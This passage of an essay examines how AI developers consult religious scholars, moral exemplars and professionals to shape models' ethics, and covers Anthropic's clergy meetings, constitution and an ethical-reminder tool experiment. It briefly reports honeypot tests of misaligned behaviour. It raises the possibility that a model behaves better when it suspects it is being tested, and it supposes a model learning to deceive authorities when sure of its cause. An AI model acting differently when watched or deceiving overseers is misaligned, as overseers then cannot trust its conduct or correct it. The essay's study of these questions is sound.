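Finally, religious authority binds only people who accept it. A Catholic may have good reason to follow her bishop on a question that puzzles her, but her Hindu neighbour doesn't. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, warned in Scientific American that religious feeling can give leaders more power to inspire obedience. People outside a tradition can still accept its arguments. Someone who has never read the Bible can agree with Landau that killing for amusement is ugly.

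The objection has less force when users ask what a religion teaches. If a Sunni couple ask an AI whether their scholars permit donor eggs, a mufti can check the reply much better than a philosopher can, and he can say where scholars differ. Whether the couple should follow the ruling is a separate question. A single overall score would combine the two, so a developer should ask the mufti whether the reply reports the teaching correctly and score the moral advice separately.

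## What have AI developers done with religious advice?

So far, AI developers have asked religious advisers broad questions rather than specific ones, such as whether a reply about donor eggs gets Sunni teaching right. Anthropic, which has consulted them most publicly, asked how good character forms and what belongs in Claude's constitution. In their published accounts, participants describe discussions and comments on a document, but none mentions a session in which clergy scored or compared Claude's replies. The talks led to one experiment, whose result Anthropic has described without giving figures.

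### A year of meetings

Anthropic's talks with religious scholars began in 2025. Christopher Olah, a co-founder who studies why AI models behave as they do, was looking for a theologian willing to discuss whether such a model could be conscious. He met Charles Camosy, a Catholic bioethicist known for his concern for animals, through the philosopher Peter Singer, and then approached thinkers from other faiths. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, a New York Times investigation republished by The Indian Express, reports that dozens of scholars took part, many under agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research. The Salt Lake Tribune, which carried the same article, reports that the participants included an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

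At the end of March 2026, about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders from churches, universities and business met with Anthropic for two days. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* lists topics ranging from how Claude should respond to grieving users to whether an AI could be a "child of God". A meeting in late April included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Mormons and Greek Orthodox Christians.

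Anthropic and OpenAI also sent representatives to the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, held in New York by the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities. Its aim differs from that of Anthropic's own meetings, according to an Associated Press report. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helps lead the project, wants religious groups to help write a set of norms that companies will follow. The organisers plan further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended, warned that religious communities have different priorities.

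On 19 May, Anthropic announced that it had talked to people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, without listing them. Six days later Olah spoke at the Vatican when Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical on AI. Anthropic has now held more than a dozen of these meetings, according to an essay by the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI. Meta, Google and Amazon have also sought religious advice, sending representatives to the Vatican.

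### What Anthropic asked for

Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended one of the meetings with Christians, told the Associated Press that staff first explained their models in lay terms, and the guests then gave feedback and discussed any moral questions the technology raised (ABC News, *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026). People who attended in late March told Scientific American that the goal was to refine the constitution. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, said that everybody at his meeting wanted to listen, but there was also "a question of what do we do with this information".

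Anthropic had already sought outside comments while writing the constitution. It thanks 17 commenters by name, including Green and two Catholic clergymen, Father Brendan McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe. It does not say what any of them changed, so people outside the company cannot tell which parts of the constitution, if any, came from the clergymen's advice.

Such a sentence could still affect how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training Claude on documents that agree with the constitution, conversations that follow it, and varied simulated tasks. Each kind of training helped reduce misaligned behaviour (conduct that goes against the developer's intentions) in "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave and which Anthropic kept out of the training. The result suggests that written principles can influence a model, but it doesn't show whether religious advice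 improved the principles.

Anthropic's staff or Claude itself also has to interpret advice about character before it can shape a reply to a user. Suppose a priest tells Anthropic that an honest person breaks bad news gently and does not wait until forced to share it. He has not said whether Claude should urge the daughter to tell her father about the bankruptcy tonight or first ask her what he wants to know. If the priest compared the two replies, Anthropic would learn what he meant and could check whether a rabbi or another priest agreed. The meetings have produced no published evidence of this kind.

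### A reminder before acting

In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation repeatedly discussed the role of other people in moral development. A mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to go against their own values. Anthropic wondered whether something similar might help a model, and gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments.

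Claude tended to call the tool just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. Anthropic found "markedly lower" rates of misaligned behaviour on several internal tests when it built the tool into Claude's decision-making.

Suppose the son has Claude manage his father's email and tells it to delete the liquidator's letter before the new will is signed. A line about not deceiving people might be enough to make Claude refuse. But readers can't tell how often the tool had such an effect, because Anthropic did not publish the rates, the number of trials or the tests. A fall from 40% to 20% would prevent twenty times as many failures as a fall from 2% to 1%, though both would halve the rate.

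Anthropic also said that it had not yet worked out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. An experiment with three conditions could separate them. These figures are invented:

| Condition | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No tool | 20% |
| Tool that returns a neutral message | 12% |
| Tool that returns the ethical reminder | 10% |

effect of pausing = 20 − 12 = 8 points
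further effect of the reminder = 12 − 10 = 2 points

With these results, four fifths of the improvement would come from stopping to think, and little from the reminder's content. A reminder about ethics could also make Claude suspect that it is being tested and behave better for that reason, so researchers should check whether the reminder helps in tasks that Claude believes are real. In May, Anthropic said it planned to share more results soon.

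Even a large effect would show only that Claude acts on its existing commitments more often when reminded of them, not that its moral views are right. The reminder would then help in the son's case, where the wrong is plain, but much less in the daughter's, where honesty and kindness may conflict. Still, the experiment is a good example of how to use advice from a tradition. The scholars supplied an idea about how people stay honest under pressure, and a developer can test it without sharing anyone's faith.

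### The pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter setting out Catholic teaching, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *Rerum Novarum* dealt with the condition of industrial workers. According to Scientific American, Leo XIV wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. He also argues against imposing algorithmic power from above in an opaque and unilateral way.

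That argument applies to Anthropic's consultations too. A company that chooses its advisers, hears them in private and decides alone what to adopt gains information but gives up no power. Anthropic can reply that it publishes the constitution in full, so anyone can criticise the outcome. Olah told the Vatican audience that commerce, geopolitics and personal ambition influence AI laboratories, so they need critics who do not share those incentives. In the newspaper column *AI能否把信仰变成道德模型* ("Can AI turn faith into a moral model?"), Geng Qingwen concludes that religion is most valuable as such a critic, and not merely as a supplier of training material. Confidentiality makes that role harder, because a critic who can't reveal unpublished research may be unable to explain her concerns.

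The pope and Anthropic also disagree about whether AI systems might have experiences. The pope holds that AI feels neither joy nor pain, according to NDTV's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness*. Anthropic says in the constitution that it is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness. Christopher Hale (2026), who writes a newsletter about the pope, relays a New York Times finding that Olah read an advance copy of the encyclical and proposed withdrawing from the launch over this disagreement. He attended in the end. Anthropic was entitled to disagree with the pope, and the episode shows that it treats religious teaching as advice rather than binding authority.

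Anthropic and its guests influenced each other at the company's own meetings. According to the New York Times investigation, one purpose of the meetings was to raise the possibility that AI could be conscious. Staff showed participants a model that repeatedly typed "I am a disgrace". Many guests arrived sceptical, and at least a few left convinced. Not all of them simply accepted what they heard. One rabbi told Olah that if Claude were conscious, Anthropic could in effect be creating slaves. Still, these guests' later opinions on AI consciousness are not independent of Anthropic's, so a developer that wants independent judgments should collect them before making its own case.

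### An average or a character?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Taken literally, this is hard to apply. Suppose 60% of the people in some country follow authorities who forbid donor sperm and 40% follow authorities who permit it. Score a ban as 0 and permission as 1:

0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.40

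A couple who ask for advice can't act on a figure of 0.40. ChatGPT could side with the majority, or recommend donors half-heartedly, a position neither side holds. It could also explain both positions, but then it would not be averaging them. The weights are also a problem, because if every person counts equally, Sikhs, who make up about 0.3% of humanity, will have almost no influence on any answer. Altman's "or whatever" suggests he did not have an exact formula in mind.

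Anthropic says that it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition, and that it is looking for "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms". This means it doesn't have to calculate how much weight to give each tradition. It is also asking religious communities about something they have practised for centuries, by raising children, training novices and trying to reform wrongdoers.

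But a developer can know how character forms and still not know which traits an AI should have. Altman's idea at least gives everyone some say in that choice, which a company may not do if it designs the character with advisers it has chosen. A developer could combine the two approaches by asking a much wider public which traits it wants and asking advisers how to train them.

### Can a developer extract morality from religion?

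Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks AI companies may mistake religion for a set of moral principles that they can separate from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways in which people live it. This would leave out doctrine, ritual and relationships. Keane adds that the picture of religion as a rule book comes mainly from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, so developers who rely on it will favour those traditions and distort others.

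Anthropic's interest in character partly answers him, since the company is asking for more than rules. But the reminder tool also illustrates his point. A mentor knows the person she advises, remembers what happened last time and can be disappointed in him, while the tool returns a few lines of text. Similarly, Claude can suggest that the daughter call a chaplain, but it can't sit with her dying father and say prayers he has known since childhood, as a chaplain can.

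The number of religious groups a developer consults depends on a contested idea of religion. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion quoted in Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*, says that before European scholars arrived, the people who practised what we now call Hinduism and Buddhism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions. One Hindu adviser and one Buddhist adviser may therefore represent much less of their traditions than those labels suggest.

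Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, worries about what AI does with the advice it receives. He says living traditions learn from one another gradually, but AI tends to throw everything together and "makes sense of none of it". The result could drift towards a middle position or towards Western religion. Anthropic replies that it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political views "with equal depth and rigor". Meetings with experts can't show whether Claude achieves this aim. A developer could test it by asking Claude the same question on behalf of believers from several traditions, and having scholars from each tradition check whether their own position is still recognisable in the answer.

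The Cosmos Institute's essay raises a related problem. When traditions conflict, a model may reconcile them before answering, so the user doesn't learn that there was a choice to make. For a question such as the one about donors, Claude can fix this fairly simply by mentioning the disagreement. Doing so for every moral question would exhaust users, so someone still has to decide which disagreements are important enough to mention.

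### Who got an invitation, and why?

Anthropic chose its advisers without a published procedure. Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, received an email, and Green was invited through a friend of a friend. Olah approached Camosy because he seemed a "safe person" with whom to discuss AI consciousness. This is a sensible way to start a conversation, but it tends to select people who already know people close to the company or are open to its concerns. Anthropic has since included more faiths and says it seeks a cross-section of political beliefs. Without a list of participants, outsiders can't check how far it has succeeded.

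How much this matters depends on what Anthropic does with the advice. If Anthropic can test an idea, as it can with the reminder, the idea is no worse for having come from a friend of a friend. But if Anthropic wants to claim that believers accept Claude's values, a handful of invited scholars can't speak for them.

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Brian Boyd handles relations with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks the outreach is partly public relations and partly earnest questioning. Green rejects the charge of "ethics washing", partly because religious thinkers would notice insincerity and the backlash would hurt the company. McGuire and Sullivan also became convinced that Anthropic's interest was genuine. Their impressions are some evidence of sincerity, but guests who accept an invitation are probably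 more sympathetic than those who decline. Carissa Véliz, the Oxford ethicist, suggests judging companies by their actions rather than their intentions. By that standard, Anthropic could best answer its critics by publishing the advice it received and saying what it changed as a result and what it rejected.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, calls the outreach a distraction at best. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that talk of making AI good assumes companies should build it. The outreach risks becoming a distraction if religious leaders discuss only the questions that companies ask them. But they can raise other questions, as the pope did when he questioned the companies' power in the encyclical.

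The advisers could also have told Anthropic about Claude's users. The Cosmos Institute complains that the company asked them how to form Claude's character but did not ask as seriously what users should remain able to do for themselves. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told the essay's author that the company had not measured whether people think better after using Claude. A good confessor or rabbi might judge his advice to the daughter partly by whether she handles the next family crisis with less help.

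## Do people who act well also judge well?

Anthropic asked religious thinkers how good character forms. A developer could also consult moral exemplars directly. Psychologists have interviewed and tested people who fed the poor for decades, pulled strangers out of danger or donated a kidney. These people differ from their neighbours mainly in what they care about and how much they will give up for it. There is little evidence that they reason better about hard cases, and researchers have hardly tested their verdicts.

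### How researchers find exemplars

Some researchers identify moral exemplars by asking experts to name them, so the results depend on the experts' moral views. A panel made up mostly of liberal professors might produce a list of liberal heroes. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues studied how 177 liberal and conservative American professors rated influential people, and concluded that the two sides rely on common standards. This is mildly reassuring, but two professors who both value fairness can still disagree about whether a particular president promoted it.

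Other researchers seek nominations from people who work in the community. For *Caring for their community*, Matsuba recruited 40 young adults nominated by health, social and religious organisations. Such organisations know their own volunteers but probably never hear of a young man who looks after his disabled brother at home.

Awards similarly miss good conduct that nobody reports. Canada gives a Medal of Bravery to people who risk their lives to save others, and a Caring Canadian Award for long voluntary service. An award committee will rarely learn of a bookkeeper who refused to falsify an account.

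A researcher can choose moral exemplars without a committee by looking for people who have made a rare sacrifice. In February 2025 Aly Coyle became the 100th person in Northern Ireland to give a kidney to a stranger, and the kidney saved the life of a six-year-old boy in England, according to *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*. But hospitals accept only healthy donors, and 92% of people who give a kidney to a stranger in the United States are white. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) attribute this partly to unequal access to health care. They also report that Black adults are overrepresented among heroic rescuers. A developer who recruited donors would therefore get a very different panel from one who recruited rescuers.

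### Colby and Damon's interviews

The best-known study of exemplars is *Some Do Care* (1992) by Anne Colby and William Damon. They drew up criteria with the help of scholars and religious leaders of varied opinions, who then suggested names. A nominee had to show:

- a lasting commitment to moral ideals that include respect for humanity in general;
- consistency between ideals and actions, and between means and ends;
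- willingness to risk their own interests for their values;
- a tendency to inspire others to moral action;
- humility about their own importance.

Colby and Damon interviewed 23 Americans, including Virginia Durr, a white Southerner who fought segregation in Alabama, and Suzie Valadez, who fed people living around a rubbish dump in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico.

The exemplars also took Lawrence Kohlberg's test of moral reasoning. An interviewer asks, for example, whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife, and then keeps asking why. Coders score the reasons, not the verdict, and assign them to a stage. Here is how people at each stage might explain why the daughter should tell her father about the bankruptcy:

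| Level | Stage | Reason for telling him |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1. Avoiding punishment | He will be furious if he finds out that she hid it |
| Preconventional | 2. Serving one's interests through fair exchange | She may need a favour from him before he dies |
| Conventional | 3. Being a good person in others' eyes | A loving daughter doesn't deceive her father |
| Conventional | 4. Maintaining the social order | Nobody could rely on wills if relatives hid the facts |
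| Postconventional | 5. Respecting rights and agreements | He has a right to the facts he needs, whatever his family's customs |
| Postconventional | 6. Following universal principles | She should accept the same treatment if she were in his place |

Kohlberg later dropped the sixth stage from the scoring because hardly anyone reached it. The exemplars scored between stage 3 and stage 5, and about half were at the conventional level. People can therefore devote their lives to others without reasoning in the way Kohlberg considered most mature.

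That doesn't mean they judge badly. Someone who says she did her work because the children were hungry has given an excellent reason, but it doesn't earn a high score on Kohlberg's scale. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* observes that even the Good Samaritan's act doesn't count as moral by Kohlberg's standards. Feminist critics have long objected that his scale undervalues care (see *Moral Development* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The study also had no comparison group, as Walker (2006) points out in *Moral Personality Exemplified*, so it can't show whether the exemplars reasoned better or worse than similar people who had done nothing remarkable.

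Colby and Damon were struck by how certain the exemplars were. Many said they never really weighed the risks, or that they had no choice. Such certainty helps a person keep going under threat, but it could make a rater careless about a case with two defensible answers. The exemplars weren't closed-minded, though. Durr, for example, grew up accepting segregation and changed her mind as an adult.

### Award winners and their neighbours

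Walker and Frimer (2007) added the missing comparison group by studying 25 winners of Canada's bravery medal and 25 winners of its caring award alongside 50 people matched to them on characteristics such as age and sex. Everyone filled in personality questionnaires, listed personal goals and told their life story, including a high point and their earliest memory. Coders then looked for recurring themes.

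Walker (2016), in *A Few Things Moral Exemplars Have Shown Me about Character*, reports that exemplars differed from the comparison group on seven of 14 variables, all of them from the life stories. The exemplars' stories contained 68% more "agency" (striving for achievement or influence), 82% more "communion" (concern for other people) and 66% more "redemption" (something good coming of a bad event). The exemplars also mentioned nearly three times as many people who had helped them.

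The personality variables greatly improved the prediction of who had won an award, even after the researchers accounted for each person's stage of moral reasoning. Something other than skill at moral argument therefore sets exemplars apart, but the result doesn't show whether it also improves their judgment.

Walker thinks that character helped to cause the good deeds. He argues that if winning an award had changed how people saw themselves, the change should have appeared in the questionnaires, which are easier to influence than a life story. This argument is not convincing, because a woman who has described her rescue to reporters, neighbours and a governor general has had plenty of practice telling a story in which frightening events turn out well. A better test would measure people before they act, but Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making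 patterns characterize six populations*, estimate that this would require following hundreds of thousands or even millions of people for at least ten years.

Frimer and colleagues (2011) used the same interviews to study how ambition and concern for others were related. Exemplars mentioned the two together more often than chance would predict, while the comparison group did not. In his dissertation, *Why be good?*, Frimer argues that the two motives compete in most people but come to support each other in exemplars. However, a man who saves a swimmer in order to be called a hero also combines the two motives.

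Frimer and colleagues (2012) analysed speeches and interviews by famous leaders, whose moral character social scientists had rated, to find out which of the leaders' goals were means to other goals. Leaders with low ratings, such as Hitler, mostly sought power to gain more power. Those with high ratings, such as Nelson Mandela, presented power as a means of helping others. But speeches show how leaders want to appear, and the social scientists probably knew some of these speeches when they rated the leaders. Aung San Suu Kyi, who was also rated highly, went to the International Court of Justice in 2019 to defend Myanmar against the charge that it had committed genocide against the Rohingya.

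### What sets extraordinary altruists apart

Studies of people who make great sacrifices for strangers depend less on reputation. Rhoads and colleagues compared 207 controls with 347 altruists of six kinds: heroic rescuers, aid workers, liver donors, bone marrow donors, and people who had given a kidney to a stranger or to someone they knew. Five of the six groups scored higher than controls on honesty-humility, a trait that involves not exploiting others for gain. Four groups reported less "personal distress", meaning they were less overwhelmed by their own feelings in an emergency.

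In one task, 275 of the participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and chose between keeping money and giving it up for someone on the list. Most people give up less for those further down. The researchers described the decline with this formula:

v = V₀ / (1 + k × N)

Here V₀ is what a person would give up for the closest person, N is the distance down the list from that person, and v is what they would give up at that distance. A small k means that their generosity falls slowly. At the model's baseline, k was about 0.061 for controls and 0.016 for people who had given a kidney to a stranger. For the hundredth person, 99 places down the list, this gives:

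controls: 1 / (1 + 0.061 × 99) = 0.14
donors to strangers: 1 / (1 + 0.016 × 99) = 0.39

Donors would give up 39% as much for a near-stranger as for the person closest to them, while controls would give up 14% as much. Rescuers and marrow donors did not differ significantly from controls on this task.

Altruists also seem to be more sensitive to fear in others. Marsh and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 20 controls. The donors' right amygdala, which helps process emotion, was larger and responded more strongly to frightened faces. The sample was small, but the finding fits the idea that donors notice distress that others miss.

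Altruists are ordinary on many other measures. They did not stand out in self-reported empathy or agreeableness, and *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) also found no difference in self-reported empathy between kidney donors and controls. Rhoads and colleagues also tested cognitive reflection. Scores on this test distinguished at most three of the six groups from controls, and a statistical model that selected the best predictors of altruism from 25 variables did not include them.

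Amormino and colleagues asked 61 kidney donors and 58 controls about their moral views. Donors attached more importance than controls to preventing harm, but not to fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. They also agreed more strongly that we should help everyone impartially, even if this requires personal sacrifice. This difference remained when the researchers removed a question about giving away kidneys. Donors were no more willing than controls to harm one person for the benefit of others.

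The difference over harm was small. Each extra point on the six-point scale multiplied the odds that a participant was a donor by 2.17, but the two groups' averages were only 0.23 points apart:

2.17^0.23 ≈ 1.2

A difference of that size raises the odds by about a fifth, so knowing someone's score would barely help to identify a donor.

### Caring more and judging better

Amormino and colleagues say that donors relatively rarely mention any process of moral reasoning, and one donor called the decision an "instant no-brainer". Some do cite explicit utilitarian principles or religious commitments. Still, the donors' achievement was to act on a view that most people already hold, that giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable.

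The daughter's problem is different because she is willing to do right by her father but doesn't know whether that means telling him about the business. A donor can be generous without knowing the answer. A donor might also put less weight on family ties than most people, because the scale on which donors scored higher includes the claim that we should not favour those close to us. A developer that recruited only donors could therefore tilt its ratings towards this kind of impartiality, which many thoughtful people reject.

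Good motives may still improve judgment. A person quick to notice fear might realise that the father keeps asking about the business because he suspects the truth. Someone who doesn't exploit others has less reason to invent excuses for the son's plan. The second advantage matters less for raters, who have no inheritance at stake.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether exemplars judge better. Researchers could give award winners and matched controls the same variants of a case and see whose verdicts change only when a relevant fact changes. Until then, developers should be wary of assuming that good people are good at everything. Members of the public surveyed by Rhoads and colleagues expected altruists to be more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience, as well as more honest and humble. Only the expectation about honesty and humility proved broadly correct.

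### Zagzebski's defence of exemplars

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives exemplars a more fundamental role. In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), she argues that we can point to good people before we have a theory of what makes them good, just as people could point to water long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O. On her account, we pick out good people by admiration that survives reflection, and then study them to learn what goodness is. She defines a virtue as a trait that we admire in them on reflection.

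On this view, exemplars do not need to explain themselves well. The psychologists Damon and Colby (2013) make a related case for studying exemplars in *Why a true account of human development requires exemplar research*, arguing that research on the general population alone gives too bleak a picture of morality. Even Kohlberg, who put reasoning at the centre of moral development, included exemplars among his methods of moral education, according to Snarey and Samuelson in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*.

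Judgment still matters in Zagzebski's theory. She defines a right act, roughly, as one that an admirable person would think the balance of reasons favours, so for hard cases we need exemplars who weigh reasons well. She distinguishes heroes, saints and sages. The Canadian medal winners resemble her heroes and the caring volunteers resemble her saints, but the daughter needs advice from a sage. The people nominated as wise in the Austrian study come closer to being sages.

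Admiration can also be mistaken. One of Zagzebski's main examples of a saint was Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020 an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women. Zagzebski can reply that we sometimes admire the wrong person and correct ourselves later, just as people sometimes mistake fool's gold for gold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a developer who had trained a model on Vanier's life would still have needed to find out what the model had learned from him. People in different cultures also admire different exemplars.

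### Training an AI on exemplary lives

If Zagzebski is right, a developer should collect records of what exemplars did instead of asking them to compare replies. This is attractive in practice because it relies on exemplars' conduct, where the evidence for them is strongest. Anthropic's work on its constitution also suggests that written material about good character can change how a model behaves.

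Deciding what a model should copy from people who act well is difficult. People who hid Jews from the Nazis lied to the police, broke the law and told almost nobody what they were doing. They were right, but a model that learned from them to deceive the authorities whenever it was highly confident in its cause would be dangerous. A human reader understands that preventing murder justified the rescuers' deceit. A developer would have to state such reasons explicitly in the training material, and would need somebody with good judgment to write them.

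Another problem is that exemplars tend to tell their life stories as redemption stories, in which suffering leads to something good. An unusual number of the caring award winners in Walker and Frimer's study had lost a child, and many seemed to have coped by finding some meaning in the loss. That outlook may well have helped them keep going. But a model trained on hundreds of such stories might assure the daughter that some good will come of her father's grief, even though he has two weeks to live and none may come.

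An assistant would probably learn more from exemplars' ordinary conversations than from their most famous deeds. A hospice volunteer whom patients and colleagues admire has probably talked to many people about things they did not want to hear. With everyone's consent, a developer could record how she does it, including what she asks first and when she stops talking. Other people could then judge whether her approach would suit the daughter and her father.

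## When do physicians, lawyers and other practitioners know better?

In 1973 the medical ethicist Robert Veatch argued that technical expertise does not carry over to value judgments. A doctor may know how well a contraceptive works and how often it causes blood clots, but she can't infer from this whether the benefit is worth the risk. People tend to ask her to judge that too, because they have good reason to trust her about the clots. Veatch called this mistake the generalization of expertise.

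If he is right, developers should be wary of the seemingly obvious policy of having doctors supervise a model's medical answers and lawyers its legal ones. The evidence mostly supports him on pure questions of value, where practitioners' own beliefs seem to affect what they do. But such questions rarely come up apart from factual ones, and practitioners often know facts that anyone would need to answer them well.

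### One ventilator, three questions

Suppose Mrs Ludford has been in a persistent vegetative state for five years and, since her stroke, can no longer breathe on her own. Her doctors want to switch off the ventilator, but her family wants it left on. They disagree about at least three things.

Part of the dispute is factual. Her doctors can estimate whether she will breathe unaided again, and how long she would live without the machine. The Ethicus study recorded what happened to patients in 37 European intensive care units after doctors limited their treatment. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* (Romain and Sprung, 2014) reports that half of the patients whose treatment doctors withdrew died within 4 hours, compared with about 14 hours when doctors withheld a further treatment. After three days, about 7% of the first group and 32% of the second were still alive. Mr Ludford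 needs estimates like these before he can decide anything, and patient records can show if a doctor gets them wrong. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* accepts that training makes doctors authorities on clinical evidence, but warns against relying on them in every context.

Another part concerns professional norms, such as whether doctors may stop treatment over a family's objections and whose second opinion they need first. Doctors know these rules better than most people, and they wrote many of them. *Same same but different*, an article on professionalism and ethics, traces physicians' right to regulate themselves to their exclusive knowledge. But the rules vary by country. Romain and Sprung note that Israeli law prohibits doctors from withdrawing a ventilator, while doctors in much of northern Europe do so routinely. Doctors can also know a norm without knowing whether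 it is a good one. In the early 1960s most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, and by the late 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. Better treatments explain some of the change, but doctors also changed their minds about what they owed a patient.

The remaining question is whether it does Mrs Ludford any good to stay alive without awareness, and how much her family's wishes should count if it doesn't. Medical knowledge does not settle this question, which is easy to confuse with the other two. A doctor who calls further ventilation "futile" may mean that it can't keep her patient alive, which she is qualified to judge. She may also mean that such a life is not worth prolonging, and Mr Ludford is as entitled to a view on that as she is.

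### Doctors' beliefs and their decisions

Medical training doesn't seem to settle moral questions about end-of-life care, since doctors' decisions vary with their religion. In the Ethicus study, when Catholic, Protestant and non-religious doctors limited treatment, they withdrew it in about half of cases (47% to 53%). Jewish, Greek Orthodox and Muslim doctors more often withheld further treatment instead (81%, 78% and 63%). Protestant doctors first limited treatment after a median of 1.6 days, and Greek Orthodox doctors after 7.6. Romain and Sprung describe these figures as coming from a survey of 3,086 physicians, but 3,086 is also the number of patients whose treatment doctors limited, so the figures almost certainly count patients.

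The influence of doctors' religion is hard to separate from that of where they work. Jewish doctors withdrew treatment in 36% of cases in northern Europe but only 6% in the southern group of countries, which included Israel. A larger successor study, *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021), covered patients who died or had their treatment limited in 199 intensive care units in 36 countries. Doctors withdrew treatment from 53% of these patients in northern Europe and 6% in Latin America.

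Values can't explain all of this variation, because laws and patients also differ. *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients* cites earlier evidence that doctors more often limit treatment for septic shock and pneumonia. Hospital records also can't show how two doctors would have treated the same patient, but the ethics consultants in the 1993 survey disagreed about identical cases.

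Surveys avoid this problem by asking every doctor the same question. Curlin and colleagues (2007) asked US physicians about legal practices to which some of them object. UChicago Medicine's *Conscience, religion alter how doctors tell patients about options* (2007) mentions terminal sedation, abortion and birth control for teenagers. Of 1,820 physicians, 1,144 replied. The researchers estimated that 86% of physicians think a doctor who objects must still present all the options, and that 71% think she must refer the patient to someone willing to help. Men, religious doctors and doctors who objected to the practices themselves were less likely to recognise these duties, with odds ratios between 0.3 and 0.5. To see what that means, suppose 90% of other doctors recognise a duty, which is odds of 9 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.4 would give:

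odds = 9 × 0.4 = 3.6
share = 3.6 / (1 + 3.6) = 78%

Most doctors in both groups would still recognise the duty. But Patient Care Online quotes the researchers' estimate that 14% of patients, over 40 million Americans, may have a doctor who sees no duty to mention treatments she finds objectionable. The estimate assumes that doctors act on their stated beliefs, and the data are from 2003. *The Association Between Religion and Healthcare Professionals’ Attitudes Towards the Conscience Clause* (Czekajewska, Walkowiak and Domaradzki, 2023) also found a link with religion in a survey of 300 health professionals in Poland. The more religious ones were more willing to accept a right to refuse on grounds of conscience.

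A doctor with these views could affect an AI system without anyone noticing. If she thinks she has no duty to mention an option, she may give full marks to a reply that leaves it out, and a user who receives such a reply will not know anything is missing.

### Would patients choose the same?

Even when professionals agree with one another, they may disagree with the people they treat. In another European study, ETHICATT, researchers asked doctors, nurses, patients who had survived intensive care, and patients' families what they would want if they had a terminal illness. Romain and Sprung give these results:

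| Would want | Doctors and nurses | Patients and families |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 21% | 58% |
| Resuscitation | 8% | 49% |
| A ventilator | 10% | 44% |

Professionals may want less treatment because they have seen what it does to dying people. If so, they know something that might change patients' minds. But these patients had been through intensive care themselves, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though they had all survived it and most had probably never watched anyone die on a ventilator. A developer can't tell from these figures whether the professionals are better informed or just want different things.

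Ubel and colleagues (1996) described a budget that could pay for either a cheap screening test for everyone, saving 1,000 lives, or a better test for half the population, saving 1,100. Among prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheap test for everyone, compared with 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making. All three groups had the same numbers, so the experts' knowledge of medicine gives no obvious reason for them to care less about equal access. They may have been more used to comparing policies by lives saved. A developer who let these experts decide how an assistant discusses rationing would build that habit into it along with their expertise.

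### How lawyers read a rule

Legal training seems to change how people read a rule when its wording and purpose conflict. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, using experiments with 5,794 people, including a survey in 15 countries. In one scenario, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a law meant to prevent accidents punishes any driver if a breathalyser detects a trace of alcohol. A driver who has just used mouthwash violates the law's wording but not its purpose, while a driver who has taken ecstasy does the reverse.

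People generally gave more weight to the wording, though how much more varied widely between countries. Legal experts gave it even more weight than laypeople did, and were more likely to disregard whether they thought the act was wrong.

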